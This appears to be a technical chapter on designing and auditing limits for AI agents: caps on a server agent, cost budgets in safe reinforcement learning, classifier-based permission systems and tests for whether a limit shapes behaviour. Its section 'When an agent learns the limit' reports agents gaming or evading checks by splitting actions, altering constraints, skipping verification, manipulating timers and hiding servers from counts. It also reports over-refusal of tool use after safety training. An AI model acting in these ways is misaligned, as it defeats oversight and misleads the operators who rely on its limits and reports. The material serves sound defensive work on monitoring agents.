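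People also approve many actions they should block. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them, depending on the type of permission system. People who had written their own permission rules had the highest approval rate, but those rules also determined which actions they saw, so the result doesn't show that writing rules made them less careful.

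Needless prompts can weaken protection. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes users who stop checking anything and let an agent run unattended once prompts arrive faster than they can read them. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites US data in which pilots followed only 62% of collision alerts telling them to climb or descend. In its simulations, pilots' responses affected safety far more than the choice between two collision avoidance systems, TCAS and ACAS X.

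The expected-cost formula for the server agent works because software enforces the cap every time. When protection depends on a person's response, the formula must also include how often people respond at each limit. Suppose a loose limit flags 80% of harmful actions and users read 90% of its prompts, so they see 72% of the harmful actions. A tighter limit that flags 95% would protect them less if it produced so many prompts that they read only half, because they would then see 47.5%.

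## Setting cost budgets when an agent is trained

The caps, alerts and monitors described so far act on a system that is already built, but developers can also apply a limit while an agent is learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which rises when the agent does something dangerous. A cost budget limits how much cost the agent may incur. Like a cap, it can have no effect or distort routine work.

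### Reward, cost and budget

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It describes the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. Every action has a reward *r* and a cost *c*. The training problem is to

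maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs, *t* counts the steps in a run, and *d* is the budget. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a forbidden area, and γ is 1, a budget of 25 allows an average of 25 such steps per run.

Suppose the highest reward an agent can get at an average cost of *x* is 10√x − x. Taking more risk raises this reward quickly at first, then more slowly, and lowers it beyond a cost of 25.

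| Budget | Cost incurred | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 36 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The last column is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is the reward the agent would gain per unit of extra budget. For budgets up to 25, λ is the slope of the reward curve, 5/√d − 1. It is exact only for small changes. At a budget of 4, λ is 1.5, but raising the budget to 5 would add only 1.36 to the reward. Above 25, λ is zero and the budget has no effect, because more risk would not increase the agent's reward.

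### How training finds the multiplier

Developers rarely know the reward curve, so training has to find the multiplier. A common method gives the agent a reward of r − λc, which makes λ the price of each unit of cost. After each round of training, the software adjusts the price:

λ ← λ + α(average cost − d)

where α is a small step size and λ can't fall below zero. The price rises if the agent exceeded its budget and falls if it had budget to spare.

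In the toy case with a budget of 16, training might start with λ at zero. The agent then incurs a cost of 25, which is 9 over budget. With a step size of 0.02, λ rises to 0.18, and the agent's best response is to cut its cost to 18.0. The next two rounds bring the cost to 16.8 and 16.4 as λ approaches 0.25. All of these intermediate agents exceed the budget, so developers should train in simulation if the violations could do real damage.

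The multiplier measures how much useful work a budget prevents, but the developer still needs near-miss data to estimate how much harm a larger budget would allow.

### Why an average budget can miss rare harm

If a budget on average cost constrains what an agent does, an optimal agent will use all of it, because it could get more reward by using any that was left. A developer who sets such a budget at 16 as a cautious upper limit should therefore expect an average cost of 16 rather than a lower one.

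The agent will also reduce cost wherever doing so loses the least reward, which may be in routine work. Suppose the server agent's cost on each task is the peak share of servers offline, and compare two versions of the agent. One has a cost of 5% on every task. The other has a cost of 1% on 98% of tasks but takes every server offline on the remaining 2%, so its average cost is about 3%. A budget of 4% for average cost would rule out the first agent, which never causes an outage, and allow the second, which causes one every 50 tasks on average.

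Jung, Cho and colleagues make the same point in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with the example of a car that can take either of two routes. One route has a lower average cost but a longer tail of very costly trips, so a budget on average cost favors it.

### Constraining the tail

The alternative is to limit how often a run may be very costly:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

where *C* is the total cost of one run, ℓ is the most a run should cost, and ε is the share of runs that may exceed it. For the server agent, the rule might be that no more than one task in 10,000 may peak above 20%. Peaks of 5% or 12% then don't count against the agent at all, so training has no direct reason to change them.

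This rule can also have no effect. The central estimate from the log is that about 7 tasks in 10,000 pass 20% when nothing stops them, so an ε of 10 in 10,000 would change nothing. If the rule does constrain the agent, an optimal agent may again use the whole allowance. The rule also ignores how far a run goes past ℓ, so a task that has already passed 20% incurs no further penalty by continuing to 40%. A stricter version limits the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of runs.

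Jung and colleagues write the rule as a limit on a quantile, the cost that only a share ε of runs exceed, known in finance as the value-at-risk. A quantile is harder to train on than an average because it isn't a sum of contributions from individual actions. Jung and colleagues therefore derive an approximate extra cost for each action. Their agent met the constraint after training, but may not have done so throughout. In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) instead estimate from sampled runs how each change to the agent would move the quantile. They report higher rewards than earlier methods with the constraint fully met.

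### Learning from the runs that stayed within the limit

An agent learns slowly from violations when they are rare. If ε is 2%, a batch of 1,000 runs from an agent that just meets the rule contains about 20 violations. A training method that records only whether each run broke the limit has the same weakness as accident counts, because it treats a run with a cost of 149 against a limit of 150 the same as a run with a cost of zero.

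Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid it with a method called Canary, which uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all runs. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

To keep the right-hand side at or below 2%, the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below ℓ, because 1/0.02 − 1 is 49 and its square root is seven. If costs were normally distributed, about two standard deviations would be enough.

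Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with an ε of 2% on three tasks: a four-legged robot running on a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot navigating among hazards (PointGoal), and a small grid with icy squares to avoid (IcyLake). They trained each method 30 times per task. The table gives the average share of runs over the limit, followed by the average reward, both from the second half of training.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
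|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69.4%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |
| Counting violations | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| Worst-case average, adjusted price | 4.8%, 48 | 4.5%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 1.00 |
| Worst-case average, restricted updates | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

Canary was the only method with an average below 2% on all three tasks, and 82 of its 90 training attempts met the target. But this reduced its reward on PointGoal to 6% of the unconstrained reward. Part of that loss comes from the inequality, which allows for distributions far worse than the real one. When Tangri and Calliess varied ε on IcyLake, the actual violation rate settled at between a quarter and half of the rate they allowed.

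A bell curve would have been much worse for estimating the risk of violations. On EcoAnt, the trained agent's average cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit. Under a bell curve, the chance of a violation at that distance would be around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

These tasks are a poor test of whether a tail constraint can leave routine work unchanged. The unconstrained agents broke the limit in a third to two-thirds of runs, so they had to change their normal behavior to meet a 2% target. The server agent rarely passes 20%, so a tail constraint should distort its work far less, but nobody has tested these methods on an agent like that.

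### Fitting a tail curve during training

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring extreme value theory into training itself. Their method, EVO, takes the average cost of recent runs and fits a generalized Pareto curve, the one used for the server log, to the runs that cost more than average. It then requires

average cost + tail allowance ≤ d

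where the allowance is how far a run near the chosen extreme would exceed the average. For a curve with scale *w* and shape *s*, the allowance is (w/s)(k^(−s) − 1), where *k* is the share of above-average runs that may go further still.

Suppose the average cost is 10, the scale is 5, and 5% of the above-average runs may exceed the allowance. With a shape of zero, the allowance is 15.0, so the average plus the allowance just meets a budget of 25. With a shape of 0.1, the allowance is 17.5 and the total rises to 27.5, so the agent has to become more careful even though its average cost is the same.

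Gao and colleagues usually fitted the curve to only 20 samples. By the earlier formula, the standard error of the shape would be about 0.22, and shapes of −0.22 and 0.22 give allowances of 11 and 21. To reduce this noise, EVO reuses runs from earlier versions of the agent, multiplying each cost by how much more or less likely the current version is to act that way. This correction gives the right average but not necessarily the right distribution, so it could distort the tail.

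EVO was tested on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, all with a cost budget of 25. It kept the average cost within budget throughout training on the running tasks, and after an early period on the navigation tasks. Gao and colleagues describe this as zero constraint violations, but their guarantee concerns the average cost, so individual runs may still have exceeded 25. Their summary score divides average reward by the share of runs that broke the constraint. EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks, but the score doesn't show how much of that lead came from fewer violations, so it can't be compared with the rates for Canary.

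In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted allowance with a constant one. The agent still met the constraint but earned less. This is reasonable evidence that even a rough tail estimate helps training, though helping training is much easier than predicting an outage rate.

### Putting near misses into the cost

Near misses affect training only if they incur a cost. The simplest way to do this is with a graded cost, which starts before the harm boundary and grows as the agent approaches it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, uses several graded costs. In one task, a robot that enters a circular hazard zone incurs a cost proportional to 1 − D/R, where *D* is its distance from the centre and *R* is the radius. In another, the cost is proportional to the square of that quantity, so a robot's foot halfway to the centre incurs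 a quarter of the maximum cost instead of half.

The choice of cost curve matters as much as the budget. Suppose the server agent's cost is zero for peaks up to 10% and rises linearly to 1 at 40%. In the log, 2% of tasks peaked above 10%, by an average of 3 points, so the average cost per task is 0.02 × 3/30, or 0.002. The engineers therefore know before training that any budget above 0.002 will have no effect.

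A budget of 0.001 would force the agent to halve its cost, but would not necessarily halve the danger. On the central estimate, tasks that peak above 30% are so rare that they contribute only about 1% of the total cost. The agent could meet the budget by lowering peaks of 12% and 15% while leaving the worst tasks unchanged.

A steeper cost would correct this. The engineers could set each task's cost to its estimated chance of continuing to 40%, which is e^(−(40 − x)/3) for a peak of *x* percent, and set the cost to 1 for any peak above 40%. Costs would then rise at the same rate as tasks become rarer, and tasks that pass 30% would contribute about 39% of the total. But this cost depends on the assumed shape of the tail, so an error in that shape would train the agent to avoid the wrong things.

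### A memory of unsafe states

Developers can also give an agent a memory of unsafe situations it has encountered. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as EVO, describes one such method, MICE, which addresses a bias in how agents estimate future cost. An agent that has exceeded its budget looks for actions with a low estimated cost. Some of these are dangerous actions whose cost it has underestimated by chance, so it keeps returning to them.

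MICE stores states in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state, the software finds the ten most similar ones in memory and adds an extra cost:

extra cost = √(Σ ξ/(D² + ξ))

where *D* is the distance between the new state and a stored one, and ξ is 0.001. An exact match contributes 1 to the sum, and a state with D² equal to 0.001 contributes one half. The software then rescales the result and adjusts its weight, raising it when the agent's cost estimates are too low and lowering it when they are too high. The extra cost fades as training continues, so it shouldn't permanently tighten the budget.

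On eight tasks similar to EVO's, MICE reduced violations during training and earned about as much reward as the methods it was compared with, or more. Replacing the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the reward. A constant of 5 also led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the benefit of MICE didn't come simply from adding cost everywhere.

The extra cost measures resemblance to past trouble, which can differ from closeness to harm. For example, two server states could look almost identical except that a backup has failed in one. The memory also contains nothing about a danger until the agent has met it. Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing data when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect. The server engineers could fill it with the 400 tasks that passed 10%, so the agent could learn from those near misses without repeating them.

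### What happened when researchers changed the budget

CRAX shows how a budget affects reward and cost. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard method that ignores costs, and with a version of PPO that adds an adjustable multiplier and a cost budget of 25. These are the results on six of the easiest tasks.

| Task | Reward, no budget | Cost, no budget | Reward, budget of 25 | Cost, budget of 25 |
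|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.6 | 100.4 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| Point Push | 64.5 | 227.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| Point Circle | 127.0 | 45.0 | 89.9 | 25.3 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12.0 |
| Walker Pathway | 8,262 | 15.0 | 8,974 | 16.6 |
| Humanoid Height | 5,230 | 20.2 | 2,793 | 6.4 |

On Point Goal, a budget of 25 cut the agent's cost by three-quarters and its reward by only 6%. The agent's cost ended up almost exactly at 25, as the theory predicts. On Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, the unconstrained agent's cost was already below 25, so the budget should have had no effect. A developer can check for this by training one agent without a budget and measuring its average cost.

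The Humanoid Height results didn't follow the theory. The constrained agent lost almost half its reward under a budget that shouldn't have restricted it, and it used only a quarter of that budget. It probably exceeded the budget of 25 early in training, when it was still clumsy, and the penalty pushed it into a cautious way of moving that it never abandoned. Whatever the cause, a budget that doesn't restrict a trained agent can still affect how the agent learns.

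Poor training can also make a cost budget seem to reduce reward more than it has to. On Point Push, a different constrained method, FOCOPS, earned 64.3 at a cost of 24.4, almost the same reward as with no budget. In a separate test, Tomilin and colleagues limited each training update to a smaller change in the agent. This raised the Point Push reward of three constrained methods, including the one in the table, from between 25 and 34 to more than 80, with costs still close to 25. Developers should therefore try to improve the training before concluding that a budget is too tight.

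Adjusting the multiplier on cost was more reliable than fixing it. Across all eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, the adjustable multiplier kept the average cost below 25 in 23 of 24 cases. Subtracting the cost from the reward, which fixes the multiplier at 1, did so in 12.

Changing the point at which cost begins can matter as much as changing the budget. In Humanoid Velocity, the robot incurs a cost for every step above a speed limit. At the harder levels, the limit was lowered to three-quarters and then half of its original value, and the constrained agent's reward fell from 2,443 to 1,594 and then 844. Some of that drop may be chance, because the unconstrained agent's reward also varied, from 5,376 to 5,966 and then 2,583, even though that agent ignores the speed limit.

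Training runs with the same budget can produce different results, so comparing budgets requires training several agents at each setting. In CRAX, the 95% interval around the average result was about ±90% with two training runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With only two or three runs per budget, a developer could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the budget.

MICE and EVO also worked with different budgets. On a navigation task, MICE kept the average cost in line with budgets of 0, 15 and 25, and EVO satisfied limits from 0 to 35. All of these experiments used simulated robots or small games, so they provide little evidence of how a language-model agent would respond to a budget.

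### When nobody knows the right budget

Developers often have to choose a budget before they know how much reward it will cost. Resilient constrained learning lets training relax the budgets, at a price. The developer sets a starting budget and a penalty h(u) for raising it by *u*. Training then raises the budget until the reward from a little more budget equals the penalty for it, which happens when

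λ = h′(u)

where h′(u) is the slope of the penalty.

Suppose an agent has two kinds of cost, each with the reward curve from the toy case, and the budgets start at 4 and 16. If relaxing either budget by u carries a penalty of 0.05u², the budget of 4 rises to about 9.9, because its multiplier was high. This increases the reward from the first activity from 16 to 21.6. The budget of 16 rises only to about 17.8.

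The method relaxes whichever constraint reduces reward the most. That can be the wrong one for safety, because a constraint may reduce reward a lot precisely when the dangerous action it prevents is very useful. For example, if an agent could finish its maintenance in minutes by restarting every server at once, the rule against doing so would have a high multiplier. The penalty therefore has to reflect harm. If the engineers can estimate from near misses how much expected harm each extra unit of cost adds, they can use that estimate as h′(u), and the method becomes the earlier calculation of the cheapest cap. They should still set a maximum that training can't relax, based on the target accident rate.

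Another approach is to choose the budget after training. A budget-conditioned policy takes the budget as an input, along with the agent's observations. The developer varies the budget from run to run during training, so that one agent learns to act cautiously when the budget is small and more freely when it is large. Operators can then change the budget without retraining the agent.

A related method, Sauté, gives the agent its remaining budget as an input. An agent that has used 24 of 25 units can then act more carefully than one that has used none, which a fixed penalty per unit of cost doesn't encourage. But in CRAX, Sauté stayed within the budget in only a quarter of cases. The result depended heavily on the discount applied to the remaining budget. At 0.95, the agents largely ignored the budget on three test tasks, with costs of 84 to 102. At 0.999, their costs were at most about 11,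 but their reward fell below zero on two of the tasks.

The server engineers could check a budget-conditioned agent by running it in the replica at several budgets and plotting its average cost against the budget. In the toy case, budgets of 4, 16 and 36 should produce costs of 4, 16 and 25. If the line levels off, raising the budget past that point has no effect on the agent's cost. A line that is flat from the start would mean that the agent ignores its budget.

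Each of these runs would also produce its own near-miss log, so the engineers could choose a budget the same way they chose the cap. They should keep the 20% cap afterwards, because a budget only influences what the agent tries to do, and software still has to stop the agent when it tries to exceed the cap.

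## Checking whether a limit is inert or shapes routine behavior

In training, a multiplier of zero shows that a cost budget has no effect. A cap on a finished agent has no multiplier, so the server engineers need other signs that their 20% cap does something useful or gets in the way of ordinary work. They can start with the intervention rate, because the software already records every stop.

### The intervention rate

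If the agent behaves as it did in the original log, the 20% cap will stop about 14 tasks in 20,000. If it stops 2 or 60 instead, the agent or its work has changed, and the engineers need to redo the estimates behind the cap.

A limit can be useful even if a log shows no interventions. Suppose the company had chosen a cap of 35%. On the central estimate, it would stop 0.1 tasks in 20,000, so a log of that size would have a 91% chance of containing no interventions. But the cap would cut expected outages from 0.91 to 0.40 per million tasks, because about 4.8 tasks per million would reach 35% and only 8% of those would overshoot to 40%. At a million tasks a year, 20,000 tasks are about a week's work, so the cap would stop no tasks in most weeks but would prevent about one outage every two years.

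The engineers would wait almost eleven weeks, on average, for the first stop. In the meantime they should check that the cap works, since a cap accidentally switched off would also record no interventions. They could order the agent to take 36% of the servers in the replica offline and see whether the software blocks the action.

A count above zero shows that a limit blocks some actions, but not that it blocks the right ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But a classifier that blocked actions at random could produce the same figure.

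When people do the intervening, the rate also depends on how closely they are paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. To test whether this means nearly all the prompts are needless, Anthropic had a research vendor swap one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Even so, a low refusal rate is weak evidence that few commands should have been refused.

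### How many interventions fall on harmless work

The share of harmless actions that a limit blocks is easy to confuse with the share of its blocks that were needless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the first share for an earlier version of the auto mode classifier, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, though with so few examples the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

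The share of blocks that were needless also depends on how common dangerous actions are. With a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, that share would vary as follows.

| Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions blocked, per 10,000 actions | Harmless actions blocked, per 10,000 actions | Share of blocks that were needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 83% |
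| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 98% |

Even 98% would not make a limit bad. Nearly all the tasks that the server agent's 20% cap stops are harmless, and the cap is still worth having if an outage is tens of thousands of times as bad as a stop. The disruption from each needless block also matters. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false block typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

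Sorting the needless interventions by cause can show what to change. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) sorted 36,689 alerts from TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, recorded around five US metropolitan areas in 2008 and 2009. In about 66% of them, the aircraft passed 500 feet apart vertically, the normal spacing between a plane under instrument flight rules and one under visual rules. Another 7% occurred at 1,000 feet, the normal spacing between two planes under instrument rules. Nearly three-quarters of the alerts therefore came when the planes were at a normal, safe distance.

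The alerts at 500 feet occur because routine traffic at that separation falls inside TCAS's vertical threshold, which is at least 600 feet. Alerts at 1,000 feet can occur when a pilot climbs quickly towards an assigned level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS has no information about the planned level-off, so it projects that the climb will continue. Many of these alerts clustered at particular points on arrival and departure routes.

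Olszta and Olson do not conclude that the threshold is wrong. In 90% of the 500-foot encounters between level aircraft, TCAS told the pilots only to keep their current vertical speed. Its designers intended this, because 500 feet leaves little time to react if one aircraft suddenly climbs or descends. Only 15% of the alerts at the two normal spacings called for a climb or descent. The study measured separation at the closest point, after the alert, so a few of these encounters may have been dangerous until the alert resolved them.

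The server engineers could sort their stopped tasks the same way. If most were runs of the same monthly update, which briefly needs 21% of the servers, they could do that update in smaller batches and keep the cap unchanged.

If a person has to deal with every intervention, the total number of interventions matters too. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineering body, collects benchmarks from the standards ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191. In steady operation, an operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. More than two alarms in ten minutes is poor. Alarm floods, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, should take up less than 1% of the time. Operators who get too many alarms stop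 believing them and ignore them.

By this standard the 20% cap is no burden. It produces 713 stops a year, or about two a day, while one every ten minutes would be 144 a day. Even a 10% cap would produce only about 55 a day. But the benchmark is based on how many alarms a person can handle, so a 10% cap could meet it and still disrupt a lot of routine work.

### Crowding just inside the limit

An agent that has learned where the limit is may change its plans to stay just below it. A count of interventions would miss this, because the limit never stops those tasks. Engineers can test for it by comparing the number of tasks that peak just below the limit with the number they would expect if the limit had no effect.

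With a 20% cap, the engineers might count the tasks that peak between 18% and 20%. The curve fitted to the original log predicts 13.5 such tasks in 20,000, plus 14.3 that would have gone past 20%. The cap stops those 14.3, and some may then finish at 19%, so as many as 27.8 tasks could peak in this range without any change in how the agent plans its work. If the engineers count 60, at least 32 of those tasks must otherwise have peaked below 18%. The agent is now working closer to the cap, perhaps because it treats the cap as an allowance.

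Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tasks were independent, a count of 60 or more would occur less than once in a million logs. Under the pessimistic tail, with a shape of 0.1, the most the engineers should expect rises to 37.6, and a count of 60 would still occur only about once in 2,000 logs. But they should check that the 60 tasks have separate causes.

Too few peaks can also be a warning. In the original log, about 385 tasks peaked between 10% and 20%. If that number falls to 50 under the cap, the agent is probably working in small batches to stay far below the cap, and the cap is changing work it was never meant to affect.

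This test comes from economics, where it is called bunching analysis. Economists first developed it to study taxes (Kleven, 2016, *Bunching*). If the tax rules change at a certain income, some people adjust their income to end up on the favorable side, and the size of the resulting cluster shows how strongly they respond. The threshold may be a "kink", where the tax on each further dollar changes, or a "notch", where the total tax bill jumps.

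*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) applied the method to English hospitals. Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours of arrival or risk fines. Records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 show a large spike in departures just before the four-hour mark.

They had no systematic records from before the target, so they estimated what waiting times would have been without it. They grouped the visits into ten-minute intervals and fitted a smooth curve to the waits below 180 minutes and above 400, which they assumed the target had not affected. They then used the curve to estimate how many waits would have fallen in each interval in between. They chose the 180-minute cut-off by eye and adjusted the upper one until the number of extra patients before four hours matched the number missing afterwards.

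Compared with this curve, the target shortened waits in the affected range by an average of 21 minutes. Patients whose waits it brought from over four hours to under four hours waited an average of 59 minutes less. Staff could have produced the spike by recording false times, but the last digits of the recorded waits suggested that they did this in less than 1% of cases.

The target also distorted medical decisions. Hospitals admitted about 12% more of the patients who left between three and four hours than Gruber and colleagues would have expected from the mix of patients. Hospitals seem to have made many of these admissions just to meet the deadline, because the researchers found no significant increase in treatment on the wards. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14%, apparently because patients got treatment sooner. That estimate assumes that staff did not pick particular kinds of patient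 to speed up, and the researchers' checks mostly supported this assumption.

Crowding therefore proves that a limit changes behavior, but the change may be good or bad. The server engineers have an advantage over the economists because they can see directly in their unenforced log what the agent did without a cap. They still have to check what the extra tasks near 19% involve. An agent that used to update 6% of the servers at a time and now updates 19% may finish sooner, but it leaves 21 points of margin for a hardware fault instead of 34.

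### Moving the limit slightly

Peaks can also cluster near a limit by coincidence. If a new update needs 19% of the servers, peaks will cluster there whatever the cap is. The engineers can test for this by moving the cap and checking whether the cluster moves too.

For example, the engineers could randomly assign each task a cap of 18% or 20%. If the peaks cluster just below 18% in one group and just below 20% in the other, the agent is responding to the cap. On live servers, tightening the cap is safer than loosening it, so they can try a looser cap of 22% in the replica. The agent needs the same information about the cap as it has in normal service. A short trial may miss habits that take months to form.

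The engineers should also compare task success, time taken and batch size, especially for the many tasks that peak near 3%. Neither cap would stop such a task, so a difference between the groups would mean the cap shapes routine work. If 95% of tasks normally succeed, the engineers need about 7,600 tasks in each group, which is less than a week's work, for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point drop.

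However, the trial can't measure how well each cap prevents outages. On the central estimate, the two caps allow 0.023 and 0.032 outages per million tasks, and detecting that difference would take more than five billion tasks in each group. The engineers have to rely on the tail estimate and measured overshoots to judge protection.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so these differences may arise because people who use auto mode work differently or on different projects.

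An easier first step is to replay the past month or year of records under the proposed settings, as the IChemE Safety Centre suggests for alarms. However, a replay can't show how the agent would respond to those settings.

### When an agent learns the limit

An agent that earns reward for finishing tasks has an incentive to get around anything that stops it. Reward hacking means raising a score in a way the agent's designers did not intend. Measured rates vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against pooling such figures because they depend on the task and the test setup. The server company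 therefore can't look up a rate for its agent and has to search its own log for signs of reward hacking.

Telling the agent to respect the limit may help, but not reliably. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and in *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results did not reliably reduce it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found that most models hacked more as tasks became harder. A tighter limit makes some tasks harder, so it could encourage the agent to look for ways around the limit.

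An agent can get around a limit by splitting a large action into permitted pieces. If the software applied the 20% cap to each task separately, the agent could run two tasks at once that each took 15% of the servers offline. Each log entry would look acceptable while 30% of the servers were down. The engineers would see more tasks that were smaller and started closer together, with a combined total higher than any single task's peak. Applying the cap to the combined total would prevent this. Anthropic similarly has Claude Code's classifier judge a chain of linked commands as one action.

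Some agents try to remove the constraint itself. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to change constraints to succeed, especially on harder tasks. Anthropic describes an agent that, after its deployment command failed a check, retried with an option that skips verification. Engineers can spot such attempts if the log records every change to the settings and what the agent did after each stop.

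An agent may also lower the measured score without lowering the risk. *EvalSafetyGap* cites reports from METR, an organization that tests AI models, of leading models manipulating the timer used to evaluate them. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that selection alone can have a similar effect. They sampled 256 replies to each of 714 test prompts from public safety benchmarks, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and used a reward model to choose the best of the rest. A separate classifier classified 9.1% of the chosen replies as unsafe with one candidate per prompt, and 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model the rate fell to 6.8%, so choosing from more candidates does not always increase the unsafe rate.

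All the chosen replies had passed the filter, so the filter's scores could not reveal the problem. The equivalent in the server log would be lower peaks with no improvement in an independent measure, such as how quickly the service responds to customers. The agent might have labelled some servers "in maintenance" so that they weren't counted. The engineers can check whether response times still rise with the recorded peak, as they did when the limit was not enforced.

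The agent can also avoid reaching the limit by doing less useful work. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training cut a small model's score on multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%, because the model had learned to refuse or avoid using tools. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a toy cleaning agent that covered dirt instead of removing it. After training with a penalty, the agent stopped covering dirt but removed only two of the four units of dirt in the time allowed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier study of 80,000 prompts that found a high correlation between models' safety and their tendency to refuse harmless requests.

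If the log listed only completed tasks, such an agent would look excellent, with low peaks and no interventions. The engineers need to record every task they assign, including those the agent declines or leaves unfinished, and check whether completion rates have fallen most for jobs that used to need many servers.

Retraining can change these results. In experiments in *TAP* (2026), skipping a safety check saved time except in a risky situation, which arose in about 10% of training runs, where it caused harm. Training on average reward made agents drop the few checks they had been making. On one benchmark, all three models violated the constraint in almost every risky run after this training. In a log of mostly safe cases, this change would appear as faster work and more skipped checks, so the engineers should repeat the crowding test and recount the skipped checks whenever they retrain the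 agent.

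## Revising the limit after deployment

Once the 20% cap is in service, the engineers have to decide when new evidence justifies changing it. They would need 30 years to confirm from outages alone that the target of 0.1 outages per million is being met, so they have to base early decisions on near misses. They need stronger evidence to loosen the cap than to tighten it.

### Why loosening needs more evidence

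Tightening the cap too far does little harm. Lowering it from 20% to 18% would stop about 13 more tasks a week, and the engineers would notice immediately. Raising it to 25% would prevent about 580 stops a year, but on the pessimistic estimate outages would rise from 0.051 to 0.19 per million tasks. At a million tasks a year, the company could easily go five years without discovering the increase.

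The log is also more informative about tighter caps than looser ones. With the cap at 20%, the engineers can count how many tasks an 18% cap would have stopped, but the log doesn't show how far past 20% the stopped tasks would have gone. Evidence about a 25% cap has to come from the replica or from a small random sample of live tasks.

The simplest warning sign is a change in the number of interventions, which should be about 14 per week of 20,000 tasks. If nothing has changed and the tasks are independent, the count will fall between 7 and 22 in about 97% of weeks. A count outside that range is a reason to investigate before changing anything, since chance alone will produce one or two such weeks a year. One faulty script may be behind a high count, and a low count may mean someone has switched off the cap.

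This check works much faster than waiting for outages. If the intervention rate doubled, the weekly count would pass 22 about 87% of the time. On the pessimistic estimate, this would also raise the outage rate to about 0.1 per million, which is the entire target.

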